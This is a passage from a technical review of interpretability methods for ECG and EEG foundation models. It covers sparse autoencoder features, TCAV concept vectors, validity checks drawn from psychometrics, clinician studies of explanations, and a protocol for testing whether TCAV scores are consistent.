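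Across 16 diagnoses, the best features averaged 0.88 and the best activations 0.78. The team picked and scored the features on the same test set, which favours the method with more candidates, but this bias is small with about 15,000 test ECGs. For a diagnosis as common as left bundle branch block, the best of 8,192 pure-noise features would reach roughly 0.55.

The features together detect hypertrophy fairly well, but none does so alone, so the layer encodes hypertrophy without a single feature for it. *Glyph* (2026), which applies autoencoders to several kinds of clinical data, describes a related problem called feature splitting, in which a dictionary learns only fine distinctions and misses the broader concept. It addresses this by training nested dictionaries, so that the smallest has to represent the coarse concepts.

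The CADENCE team also had a language model describe 1,000 features and predict, from the description alone, how active each would be in new excerpts. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.65. The 1,000 features came from 2,991 that had passed a filter. The team added one of the filter's criteria after a pilot in which almost all the failures came from features that the criterion now excludes. Even a good description may not distinguish one feature from another, since two of the three published examples share the name "aVR pre-QRS notch".

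The team then applied the unchanged dictionary to PTB-XL, which comes from a different country and has labels from cardiologists. The best features averaged 0.825 on five broad diagnostic classes, compared with 0.720 for the best activations. These classes differ from the original diagnoses, so the team had to match features to them again. The dictionary is therefore useful on other ECGs, but the averages do not show that each feature kept its meaning. The evidence that features did so is limited to a few examples, such as a fibrillation feature that was active between heartbeats in a recording from each collection.

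### Training the dictionary again

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so a second run may find different features. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026), which shares two authors with *CADENCE*, measures how much the features differ between runs. Duan and Qiu trained 450 autoencoders on PTB-XL, one for each combination of six ECG foundation models, five depths, five dictionary sizes and three random seeds. They trained another 450 on 100,000 ECGs from the American collection MIMIC-IV-ECG. The foundation models stayed fixed, so any difference between seeds comes from the autoencoder.

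For each pair of seeds, Duan and Qiu matched up to 256 of the most active features from each dictionary, choosing the pairs that gave the highest cosines. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, the average cosine ranged from 0.29 for CSFM to 0.38 for ECG-FM. Identical dictionaries would give 1, and random directions matched in the same way would give about 0.1. If gradients pointed in random directions, two features with a cosine between 0.29 and 0.38 would have sensitivities of the same sign for only about 60 per cent of recordings. A minority of features may still recur almost unchanged across seeds, which the average would not show.

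The subspaces, which contain all linear combinations of the selected features, agreed better than the individual features did. Their overlap was 0.70 to 0.78, whereas random subspaces of this size would score about 0.33 on the usual measure. CSFM had the least stable features but the most stable subspace. This can happen when two dictionaries represent the same subspace with different features. For example, if one finds perpendicular features p and q, and the other finds (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, the subspaces are identical, but no feature in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.71 with a feature in the other.

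*CADENCE* does not compare results across random seeds, so its claim that feature 5530 detects premature beats applies to one training run. A CAV built from labelled ECGs does not depend on the dictionary, so it is the more stable definition in this respect.

Conclusions about whole models depended less on the settings. Duan and Qiu ranked six models, which form 15 pairs, by reconstruction quality and by how well single features tracked clinical measurements. Changing the dictionary size never altered the reconstruction ranking and reversed at most two pairs in the other. Changing the rule for how many features may be active reversed up to three pairs. The same models led both rankings in both collections. The leader did change between collections for coverage, the share of measurements that some feature tracks with a correlation of at least 0.2, but the second collection had only 7 measurements,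 compared with 49 in the first.

Unlike *CADENCE*, the benchmark found that in all six models the best single activation tracked the measurements better than the best discovered feature did. For CSFM, the average correlation was 0.30 for the best activation, 0.27 for the best feature, and 0.19 for features from a dictionary of random directions. The disagreement could arise because *CADENCE* uses diagnoses and each feature's peak value, while the benchmark uses continuous measurements and picks its features on separate training data. Whether discovered features are "cleaner" than ordinary activations therefore seems to depend on how a study matches them to diagnoses or measurements.

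Reconstruction also loses clinical information. The features reproduced about 96 per cent of the variance in CSFM's activations, but a regression on all the features predicted the measurements with an average correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.65 for a regression on all the original activations. A labelled CAV could partly reflect the small share of the variance that the dictionary leaves out.

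### What a model encodes and what it uses

A match between a feature and a diagnosis shows only that the model encodes the diagnosis. To test whether features also affect predictions, CADENCE trained linear classifiers on CSFM's last layer, found the feature that contributed most to each classifier's output, and set it to zero in 80 ECGs. The raw output for left bundle branch block fell by 0.62, while zeroing two control features had no effect.

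Much of this result follows from how the team selected the feature and one of the controls. If the classifier has weights u, removing feature i changes its output by −zᵢ(u · wᵢ), averaged over the pieces. The team chose the feature with the largest such contribution and a control perpendicular to u. The team also added the classifiers itself. The experiment therefore shows that one feature can control such a classifier, but not that a diagnostic product built on CSFM would depend on that feature.

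In a stricter test, Duan and Qiu adjusted each intervention to have the same effect on its target, then measured the side effects on other concepts. Intervening on features had smaller side effects than intervening on single activations in all five models that qualified. For CSFM, however, the side effects of intervening on features were still 0.94 times as large as the intended effect (2.13 times for activations), and only 11 of the 49 concepts could be tested.

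For EEG, *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) most clearly separates what a model encodes from what it uses. It starts from 63 standard EEG measures, such as the power in each frequency band, and does not use an autoencoder. It examines three foundation models, each adapted to five tasks: detecting depression, stress and seizures, classifying seizure types, and scoring sleep stages. This gives 945 combinations of model, task and measure. A measure counts as encoded if a linear regression can predict it from a layer's activations. It counts as used if erasing it from that layer hurts the model's performance on the task more than erasing a random direction does.

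The erasure removes the directions in which the activations covary with the measure. For a yes-or-no property, that direction is μ(concept) − μ(comparison), the simplest CAV. The method therefore tests the effect of deleting the CAV, which complements TCAV's test of a small step along it.

The regressions found that 847 of the 945 combinations (90 per cent) were encoded, and 648 (69 per cent) were also used. Nearly a quarter of the encoded combinations therefore failed the test for use. The team concludes that claims based on such regressions need to be tested with an intervention before they are taken to show what a model relies on.

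Even 69 per cent may be too high, because EEG measures are correlated, and erasing theta power also erases part of any measure correlated with it. Erasing a random direction is a weak control for this, since a random direction is correlated with few measures. One model, LaBraM, appeared to use all 63 measures to detect seizures. The models also differed on the same task. For stress, one used 6 measures, another 29 and the third 47.

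Interventions on the recording itself have a similar weakness. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) filtered the alpha rhythm out of EEGs and measured how much the activity of the autoencoder features changed. Averaged over 27 combinations of model, dataset and depth, the change was 7.33 times as large as when they removed an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz. But alpha is a much stronger signal, so removing it alters the recording more. When they weakened the alpha filter so that both edits distorted the recording equally, the ratio fell to 1.42. The features that had seemed most specific to alpha had an average correlation of −0.07 with alpha power in unfiltered recordings, so it would have been wrong to call them alpha detectors.

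### Discovered features and labelled CAVs

A feature direction and a CAV from the same layer are both lists of 768 numbers in CSFM, so one can compare them directly. Subtracting the average reconstruction of the comparison examples from that of the concept examples gives

CAV ≈ d₁w₁ + d₂w₂ + … + d₈₁₉₂w₈₁₉₂

where dᵢ is the difference in feature i's average strength between the two sets. A labelled CAV is thus a mixture of features, and it matches a single feature only if one term dominates. If it consisted of m perpendicular features in equal parts, its cosine with each would be 1/√m, or 0.5 for four features and 0.1 for a hundred. The AUROCs above suggest that left bundle branch block may be close to the first kind of case, and that hypertrophy is not.

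As with two labelled CAVs, a high cosine similarity would not guarantee the same influence on the output, because the smaller terms in the mixture can together reverse the sign of the sensitivity.

No published study appears to have compared a labelled CAV with a discovered feature for the same clinical term in an ECG or EEG model, either by direction or by influence on the output. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues came closest by computing the dot product of each labelled CAV with every feature direction, but they ignored its sign, used it only to rank the features, and published no values. Their intervention suggests that "abnormal" is a broad mixture, because they had to reset 164 of 1,024 features before the spectrum of an abnormal EEG fully matched the normal range. They write that their method "verifies rather than discovers", since it can examine only labelled concepts.

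*CADENCE* describes each concept by the average strength of every feature in ECGs that show it, relative to all ECGs, which amounts to a difference-of-means CAV written in terms of features. The rule "QRS of at least 120 milliseconds" and the labels for conditions that widen the QRS complex belong to a group of concepts with cosines of 0.80 to 0.87. These high values are unsurprising because the concepts are related and share many recordings. *CADENCE* also defines a long QT interval both by report keyword and by measurement, and comparing those two would be a proper test of two definitions.

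The two approaches can disagree without either being wrong, because discovery can find patterns that no analyst thought to label. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2025), in *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*, clustered a network's activations at each time step and used gradients to score each cluster's importance. In one artificial dataset, a small added shape distinguished the two classes. The networks classified every validation series correctly, but the most important cluster was the uninterrupted background, not the shape. A TCAV analysis that tested only the shape would not have detected the background's importance.

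The team repeated the work with three architectures and ten seeds but compared the clusters only with the known patterns, so the results do not show whether the same concepts appear across architectures and seeds. Even concepts that do recur may not reflect physiology. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports that these models encode the patient's identity, and that erasing this information can make clinical markers easier to decode.

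## What agreement between definitions says about trust in an explanation

Suppose filtered and simulated theta rhythm both score 0.9 for the class "abnormal EEG". Anyone who trusts the explanation more because of this match is relying on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Both definitions mean the same thing by "theta rhythm".
2. The errors in the two sets of examples are independent.
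3. The scores agree.
4. Therefore the scores reflect theta rhythm and not the way the analyst produced the examples.

### Testing the argument

Whether two definitions share a meaning depends on what the analyst intends. If "theta rhythm" means only the waveform, the drowsiness that often accompanies it is a confound, but if it means theta as neurologists see it in patients, a simulated wave omits part of the concept. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes the same problem in psychological tests. A habit of agreeing with every statement distorts most questionnaires, but it is the trait of interest for a psychologist who studies acquiescence.

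Agreement between definitions is most informative when their errors are independent. Suppose a network ignores theta, but each definition has a 20 per cent chance of scoring high anyway because of a confound. If the confounds are unrelated, both definitions will score high 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If half of each definition's risk comes from a shared flaw, such as unsuitable comparison examples, both will score high about 11 per cent of the time. Adding a third definition with the same flaw would hardly help, because all three would still score high about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for three independent definitions.

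Agreement between definitions is also easy to overrate. Two definitions can get the same score even when their sensitivities for individual recordings are opposite. Near the output, where each run may give a score of only 0 or 1, two definitions with unrelated CAVs would match in about half of all runs.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the network might respond the same way to any unusual signal. The analyst also has to show that other concepts score differently.

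### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have long had to measure traits they can't observe directly, such as honesty. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two very similar methods of measuring the same trait, and validity as agreement between two very different ones. Because methods can be more or less alike, Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as regions of one continuous scale.

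Comparisons of TCAV scores also fall along this scale. Redrawing spikes from the same pool tests reliability, and comparing spikes from Philadelphia with spikes from Aachen tests it more strictly. Comparing filtered with simulated rhythms, or expert-marked with computer-generated spikes, is closer to testing validity.

A method can be reliable without being valid. In their study of ECG heat maps, Arends and colleagues also replaced the weights of one trained network with random values, layer by layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then lose all resemblance to the original. For three methods, some resemblance remained even when the whole network was random. One was SmoothGrad, which had been the most stable across retrained networks. Part of its stability may therefore come from the ECGs or the method itself rather than from what the networks learned.

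### Agreeing on one concept and telling several apart

Campbell and Fiske ask for evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that different methods agree on the same trait, and discriminant validity means that measures of different traits do not agree too closely, even when they use the same method.

One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, almost as high as the reliability of the ratings (0.82 and 0.80). But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings may have captured a general impression of each child more than either trait.

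For EEG rhythms, concepts take the place of traits, and concept generation strategies take the place of methods. Suppose an analyst computes the sensitivity of each recording under several definitions and finds these correlations:

| Pair of definitions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Filtered theta and simulated theta | 0.6 |
| Filtered theta and simulated delta | 0.3 |
| Filtered theta and filtered delta | 0.7 |

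Filtered theta resembles filtered delta more closely than it resembles simulated theta, so the filtering may matter more than the rhythm, even though the 0.6 between the two versions of theta looks like good agreement on its own. The 0.3 is a useful background level because that pair shares neither the rhythm nor the strategy. Shared comparison examples can inflate all three figures. Campbell and Fiske therefore look at how far agreement on one trait exceeds the background, which they call relative validity.

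Brenner and colleagues have five rhythms and two strategies, so they could fill in such a matrix. Their scores provide some discriminant evidence, because alpha, beta and gamma did not reach significance under either strategy. The South Korean heart-failure study provides little evidence of either kind, since it used one strategy and included no concept that the team expected to score low.

### Three readings of disagreement

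When two definitions give different scores, the cause may be noise, a flaw in one of the definitions, or a name that covers two concepts.

Noise should shrink as the analyst adds examples from new patients. If a flaw makes the definitions disagree, fixing it should remove the disagreement. For example, the analyst could trim comparison EEGs that are too long.

If the scores from two definitions still differ after the analyst adds data and makes repairs, this suggests that the definitions describe different concepts. One possible example is irregular heartbeats during fibrillation and irregular heartbeats caused by premature beats. The analyst should name the two concepts separately, since an average of their scores would describe neither.

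Sometimes a concept's name does not correspond to any distinct property. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of "social intelligence" with subtests on memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states. The subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, no more strongly than with subtests of general mental alertness. The same could be true of a concept such as "general deterioration" in hospital records.

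Analysts who choose between these readings after seeing the scores may be tempted to call a definition flawed just because they dislike its result.

### Agreement with medical expectation

Researchers often support an explanation by pointing out that it matches medical knowledge. Brenner and colleagues write that the high scores for spikes and periodic discharges confirm the medical expectation. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, which ranks ECG measurements by importance, calls a similar match "reassuring".

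A match between TCAV's explanation and what neurologists know about spikes is evidence that the explanation is correct. Neurologists learned about spikes from patients, not from the network, so their errors are unlikely to coincide with TCAV's. But medical knowledge is about disease, and a network may detect disease in some other way. A faulty explanation method that always returned the textbook answer would also match.

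An explanation can also be built to match what experts expect. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) explained a network that recommends insulin doses, using penalties to push the explanations towards accepted medical rules, such as the rule that a fall in blood glucose is not a reason to give more insulin. The overlap between the explanations' ten leading factors and those chosen by experts rose from 58.6 to 80.6 per cent. The penalties changed the explanations, not the network that set the doses, so the closer match is not evidence that the network reasons more like a doctor. An analyst who tries several definitions of a concept and keeps the one that gives the expected score produces the same kind of match, usually without intending to.

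People also check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician in HIV care describes opening an explanation only when the prediction conflicts with their own view. This saves time, but a clinician who does this would miss cases where the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

A match is more convincing when the analyst predicted it and the prediction could easily have been wrong, as with the opposite effects of left-fist and right-fist recordings.

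### What agreement leaves open

Even very good agreement between definitions cannot rule out a confound that they all share, and it gives no information about confounds that nobody has thought to define as concepts. Brenner and colleagues cite earlier work that found explanations of trained networks poorly suited to finding spurious patterns the user does not already suspect.

Agreement between definitions also does not establish that the concept causes the prediction. Adding theta waves to a real EEG might not move the activations along the CAV, or might move them so far that the sensitivity no longer applies. Testing the causal claim would require changing only the rhythm in the recording and measuring the change in the output.

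Agreement within one network does not carry over to a retrained one, as the reversals in the fibrillation study showed. Agreement also does not mean the prediction is correct. If the network classifies a healthy, drowsy person's EEG as abnormal because of theta, explanations using any good definition of theta should give the same reason for the mistake.

### Whether explanations help clinicians decide

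Clinicians need appropriate reliance, which *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Greater trust alone does not ensure this. In a survey reported in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that explanations of heartbeat classifications increased their trust, but the survey did not test whether they could tell correct classifications from incorrect ones.

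Three experiments separate the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images. The explanations compared parts of each image with images from the training data. In an experiment by He and colleagues, eight clinicians received 40 insulin cases. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, with heat maps as explanations.

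| Task and measure | Without AI | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal age, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Insulin dose, average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Brain scans, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

The further improvement from the explanation was not statistically significant in any of the three experiments. The first two samples were small enough that a real benefit could have gone undetected. But the explanation came last in all three experiments, so practice may account for some of the gain.

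The averages also hide differences between clinicians. In the ultrasound study, four of the ten made larger errors with explanations than with predictions alone. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8 per cent of cases without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them, not a significant difference. However, the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose by a small but significant amount.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation in a larger experiment, in which 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people each saw 12 skin images. Participants saw either a bare prediction with its confidence level or one that came with a heat map, similar images or an explanation by a language model. According to Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the physicians did best with the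 bare prediction. DHInsights reports that the language model's explanations helped physicians' confidence better match whether they were right.

For lay people, the language model's explanations amplified the effect of the AI's advice. They raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 when it was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 for the prediction alone. Because the AI was right on ten of the 12 images, average accuracy rose more with explanations than without. If the AI had been right on only half the images, the same effects would have lowered average accuracy by 3.9 points with explanations and 3.0 without. A gain in accuracy therefore does not show that people have learned to recognise bad advice.

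*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an older experiment with 457 clinicians that tested whether explanations expose a biased model. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias, and the model lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when explanations were provided.

Some evidence favours explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that 63 surgeons and physicians accepted advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation, though accepting more advice is an improvement only if the advice is good.

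None of the experiments on ultrasound, insulin, brain scans or skin images used TCAV, so they are only indirect evidence about it. They suggest, however, that a wrong explanation can do harm. When He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with shuffled ones in ten cases, the benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior doctors. Checking a concept's definition could prevent some wrong explanations, but nobody has tested whether clinicians make better decisions when they know that a score has passed such a check.

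### What different users need

A developer looking for bias should investigate when any definition of a concept scores high, rather than wait for definitions to agree. Suppose two independent definitions of "recorded at hospital A" each have a 70 per cent chance of detecting a real bias and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. Investigating when either scores high would catch 91 per cent of real biases, compared with 49 per cent if both had to score high. The false alarm rate would rise from 1 to 19 per cent, but a false alarm leads only to some further checks.

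A clinician has to decide about one patient, but a TCAV score describes a whole class. A score of 0.9 means that the concept does not push the output towards the class for one recording in ten, and this patient's recording may be one of them. The clinician would need to know whether the definitions agree on this recording and whether the concept is present in it. Brenner and colleagues advise against using TCAV on single recordings because the results may be unstable. The model's accuracy on similar patients may be more useful. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study of 23 clinicians in England, the clinicians valued explanations of ECG software but did not consider them essential as long as the system was accurate.

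A regulator reviews a particular version of a device, so the manufacturer should test that version and repeat the tests after retraining. The file should include the concept examples and comparison examples, because a reviewer cannot interpret a score for "spikes" without them. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can "correctly interpret" its output. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues object that this requirement assumes explanations improve oversight, when some clinicians in their study did worse with explanations. Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, separate the evidence a medical AI needs into the model's performance, the faithfulness of its explanations and the effect on clinical decisions. Agreement between definitions contributes only to the evidence on faithfulness. To measure the effect on decisions, they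 call for randomised studies that compare clinicians who see only predictions with clinicians who also see explanations, and that count how often each group overrides the model's errors.

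## How to test whether TCAV scores are consistent

No established standard exists for testing whether TCAV scores stay consistent when a concept is defined differently. The protocol below combines checks from the studies of EEGs, ECGs, hospital records and images with statistics that other fields use to measure agreement. None of those studies carried out the whole protocol. The running example is a network that detects abnormal EEGs, with theta rhythm defined in two ways, by filtering and by simulation. All numbers for this example are invented.

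### Decisions to make before computing scores

An analyst who picks the definition, layer or threshold after seeing the scores can nearly always find some agreement. The protocol therefore starts with the analyst writing down what the concept means (for example, "activity at 4 to 7 cycles per second in an awake adult"), which strategies will produce the examples, and which layers to test.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and propose a layer consistency score:

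layer consistency = |2 × (share of layers scoring above the random baseline) − 1|

The baseline is the average TCAV score of random CAVs. The result is 1 if the TCAV scores in all layers fall on the same side of the baseline and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 on the synthetic images, where 23 per cent of individual results were 0.5 or lower, and 0.87 on photographs, where 14 per cent were. If the scores in four layers fell above or below the baseline at random, the result would average 0.38. The plan should specify whether the strategies have to agree in every layer or only in one main layer.

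The plan also lists the concepts. A longer list makes rankings easier to compare, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found in studies with people that explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts. They also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain, and argue for using only concepts that are easy to learn.

Finally, the analyst sets a threshold for each level of agreement. TCAV has no accepted thresholds, so the choice depends on the claim. A claim about abnormal EEGs as a class requires matching scores, a claim about one patient requires matching signs, and a claim that spikes matter more than theta requires a matching order. In the example, the analyst requires scores within 0.10 of each other, a kappa of at least 0.6 and a rank correlation of at least 0.9 (defined below). The analyst sets no threshold for the cosine, which only helps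 explain disagreements.

### Matching the examples

The two sets of theta recordings should differ only in how the analyst produced the rhythm, so they need the same length, sampling rate, channels and overall amplitude.

The position of an event in the window also affects TCAV scores. Nicolson and colleagues built one CAV from images with stripes on the left and another from images with stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand CAV scored high, while the right-hand one often did not differ from chance. An analyst who centres every expert-marked spike but scatters the simulated ones across the window could create a similar gap in scores.

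An analyst can detect this problem from the CAV if the layer preserves position. In the earliest layer that Brenner and colleagues tested, a CAV has a separate list of numbers for each of 50 positions in time. The CAV's length at each position is the square root of the sum of the squares in that list. These lengths, which Nicolson and colleagues call spatial norms, show which parts of the input contribute most to the sensitivity. If the lengths peak in the middle under one strategy and are flat under the other, the analyst can shift all examples by random amounts and try again.

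The analyst first tests both strategies with the same comparison examples, so that these examples cannot cause a difference in scores. But a shared comparison set can also make CAVs look more alike than the concepts are. The analyst therefore repeats the test with a separate set for each strategy, taken from different patients and processed in the same way as the concept examples. Filtered theta is then compared with EEGs filtered to randomly chosen bands, and simulated theta with simulated waves of random frequency.

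If the agreement drops, the shared set may have produced part of the original agreement. The drop may also occur because the repeat tests only whether theta matters more than other rhythms. An intermediate run, with unprocessed EEGs from two separate groups of patients, shows how much of the drop comes from sharing comparison patients.

### Separability and redraws

For each strategy and layer, the analyst tests separability against a permutation null, which is the range of accuracies the classifier reaches when the labels "concept" and "comparison" are randomly shuffled. If 20 of 1,000 shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (20 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) = 0.021. Mincu and colleagues resampled their examples 100 times, shuffled the labels ten times in each resample, and required both the balanced accuracy and the AUROC to beat the null.

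A fixed threshold can be too lenient. In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the F1 scores of classifiers for skin-lesion concepts with a baseline of 0.5. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true cases found. The average F1 was 0.705, but if half the examples show the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.67 and a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

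Each layer needs its own test. Brenner and colleagues found that classifier accuracy was lowest in the final layers. Scores from those layers might otherwise seem the most relevant because the layers are closest to the output.

The shuffle has to account for which windows come from the same patient. If all of a patient's windows have the same label, they should still share one label after the shuffle. If a patient supplies both concept and comparison windows, the analyst shuffles the labels within that patient. Shuffling every window separately treats the windows as independent, which makes the null distribution too narrow and lets weak classifiers pass.

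For each redraw, the analyst samples patients with replacement, keeps all their windows, rebuilds the CAV and recomputes the score. The standard deviation of the scores across redraws estimates the score's standard error. Dividing it by the square root of the number of redraws would be a mistake, because extra redraws add no patients. With 200 redraws, this would wrongly reduce a standard error of 0.08 to 0.006. For simulated theta, each redraw uses newly generated waves and new comparison patients. The scores may vary less as a result, but that does not make simulation the better way to define the concept.

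### Directions and signs

Sampling noise lowers the cosine between two CAVs even when the definitions are equivalent, so the cosine between strategies needs a benchmark. The analyst splits the patients into two halves, builds a CAV from each half and takes the cosine between the two. This gives a redraw cosine for each strategy. For CAVs built from independent samples of the same size,

corrected cosine ≈ cosine between strategies / √(redraw cosine of A × redraw cosine of B)

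estimates the cosine that unlimited examples would give. Suppose that filtered and simulated theta have a cosine of 0.42, and that their redraw cosines are 0.60 and 0.70. The corrected cosine is 0.42/√0.42 = 0.65. Noise accounts for some of the difference between the CAVs, but they would still point in different directions with unlimited data.

The correction fails if the CAVs share comparison patients, because the shared noise inflates the cosines. It is also unstable when a redraw cosine is close to zero, and the corrected cosine can then exceed 1. Even a reliable cosine does not show how many recordings have directional derivatives that change sign.

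Cohen's kappa measures agreement on the signs and corrects it for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of recordings whose sensitivities have the same sign under both strategies. Chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the two TCAV scores. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. In the example, the 200 abnormal EEGs divide as follows.

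| | Simulated theta: positive | Simulated theta: not positive |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered theta: positive | 130 | 30 |
| Filtered theta: not positive | 20 | 20 |

The TCAV scores are 0.80 for filtered theta and 0.75 for simulated theta. The signs match in 75 per cent of recordings, but chance would give 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.29. Kappa can be much lower even when the scores are identical, as with vectors A and B in the opening section's example, which have a kappa of −0.33.

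The kappa between strategies should also be compared with the kappa between redraws under the same strategy. If two halves of the filtered data had a kappa of only 0.35, then 0.29 between strategies would be about as high as the sample allows. In the example, the halves have a kappa of 0.70 under each strategy, so noise is not the main reason for the low agreement between strategies.

The analyst can also repeat the calculation without the recordings whose sign is uncertain. Schnoor and colleagues call a sign "resolved" if the sensitivity is more than 2.576 standard errors from zero. If kappa rises sharply among recordings resolved under both strategies, most of the disagreement came from borderline cases. The analyst should report how many recordings remain, since a high kappa on 30 of 200 is little evidence of agreement on the rest.

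Kappa is unreliable when nearly all signs are the same. If both strategies score 0.95 and agree on 184 of 200 recordings, kappa is only 0.16, because chance agreement is already 90.5 per cent. If every sensitivity is positive under both strategies, kappa is undefined. This also happens at layers where every recording has the same gradient. The four counts in the table are therefore more informative than kappa alone. The usual formula for kappa's confidence interval assumes independent items, but all the recordings share the same two CAVs, so the interval should come from the patient redraws.

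### Scores: why significance does not show agreement

A significant TCAV result shows only that a score differs from chance, so two strategies can both give significant results without agreeing. For example, scores of 0.60 and 0.95 can both be significant, and so can scores of 0.10 and 0.90 in a two-sided test.

A non-significant difference between TCAV scores does not show that they agree. With fewer patients, a test can miss larger differences, so if non-significance counted as consistency, scores would pass more easily in a small study than in a large one.

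An equivalence test starts by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as a margin, here 0.10, rather than zero. The analyst rejects this assumption only if the data rule it out. To check, the analyst computes a 90 per cent confidence interval, the observed difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, and concludes that the scores are equivalent if the whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one for each limit. The next table shows both kinds of test applied to four invented results.

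| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test of difference | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.31 | Not significant | Undecided |
| 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.12 to 0.18 | Significant | Differ by more than the margin |
| 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.02 to 0.06 | Significant | Equivalent |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.07 | Not significant | Equivalent |

The ordinary test is misleading in two of these cases. In one, the difference is not significant, but the true difference could be as large as 0.31. In the other, the difference is significant but too small to matter.

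The margin should reflect the smallest difference that would change a conclusion. If it were based on the noise in the data, noisier studies would have a wider margin, which would make their scores easier to call consistent. The standard error should come from redraws. When the two strategies share a comparison set, each redraw should use the same comparison patients for both. The analyst then takes the difference between the two scores within each redraw, which cancels the noise they share. Schnoor and colleagues paired their redraws this way when they compared scoring methods.

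Equivalence tests can mislead when scores are near 0 or 1, because two strategies can both score 0.99 even if their sensitivities differ greatly in size. The formula with 1.645 also works poorly there, so percentiles of the redrawn differences are safer. Having more examples can by itself make one strategy's scores more extreme than the other's.

### Rankings and the combined result

Spearman's rank correlation shows whether two strategies put the concepts in the same order. For n concepts without ties,

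rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose filtering and simulation give the same ranking of the five EEG rhythms, except that beta and gamma swap places. Two ranks differ by 1, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Random rankings of five concepts would match at least this well 4 per cent of the time. With three concepts, even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

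Rank correlation can also be high because the concepts are easy to rank, as when a list mixes spikes and periodic discharges with concepts that obviously do not matter. It ignores the size of the scores, so it would still be 1 if one strategy scored every concept 0.2 lower than the other. Near-ties can lower the correlation, because a tiny change in score can swap two concepts.

The example now has a result at each level.

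| Level | Result | Pass mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Corrected cosine 0.65 | None | Directions differ |
| Single recordings | Kappa 0.29 | At least 0.6 | Fail |
| Score | Difference 0.05, interval 0.02 to 0.08 | Within 0.10 | Pass |
| Ranking | Correlation 0.90 | At least 0.90 | Pass |

Theta shifts the model's prediction towards "abnormal" for about the same share of abnormal EEGs under both definitions, and its rank among the rhythms is stable. The analyst can report both findings but cannot tell a neurologist that theta had this effect in a particular patient's recording, because the answer too often depends on the definition.

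### Controls with known answers

Two strategies for defining a concept can give similar TCAV scores because the network responds to any unusual signal, so the test needs concepts that should not matter. Random CAVs are not enough, because a baseline without any concept does not show how the network responds to a filtered or simulated recording. Schwinghammer and colleagues computed such a baseline by training 160 classifiers on randomly labelled images, and the TCAV scores averaged 0.51 for one class and 0.48 for the other.

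Each strategy should also produce an unrelated concept for comparison. For EEG, one candidate is mains hum, the 50 or 60 Hz interference from power lines, which an analyst can either isolate from real recordings by filtering or simulate. If hum scores as high as theta under both strategies, their agreement on theta is not convincing. The network may be responding to the processing, or it may have learned that noisier recordings tend to come from sicker patients.

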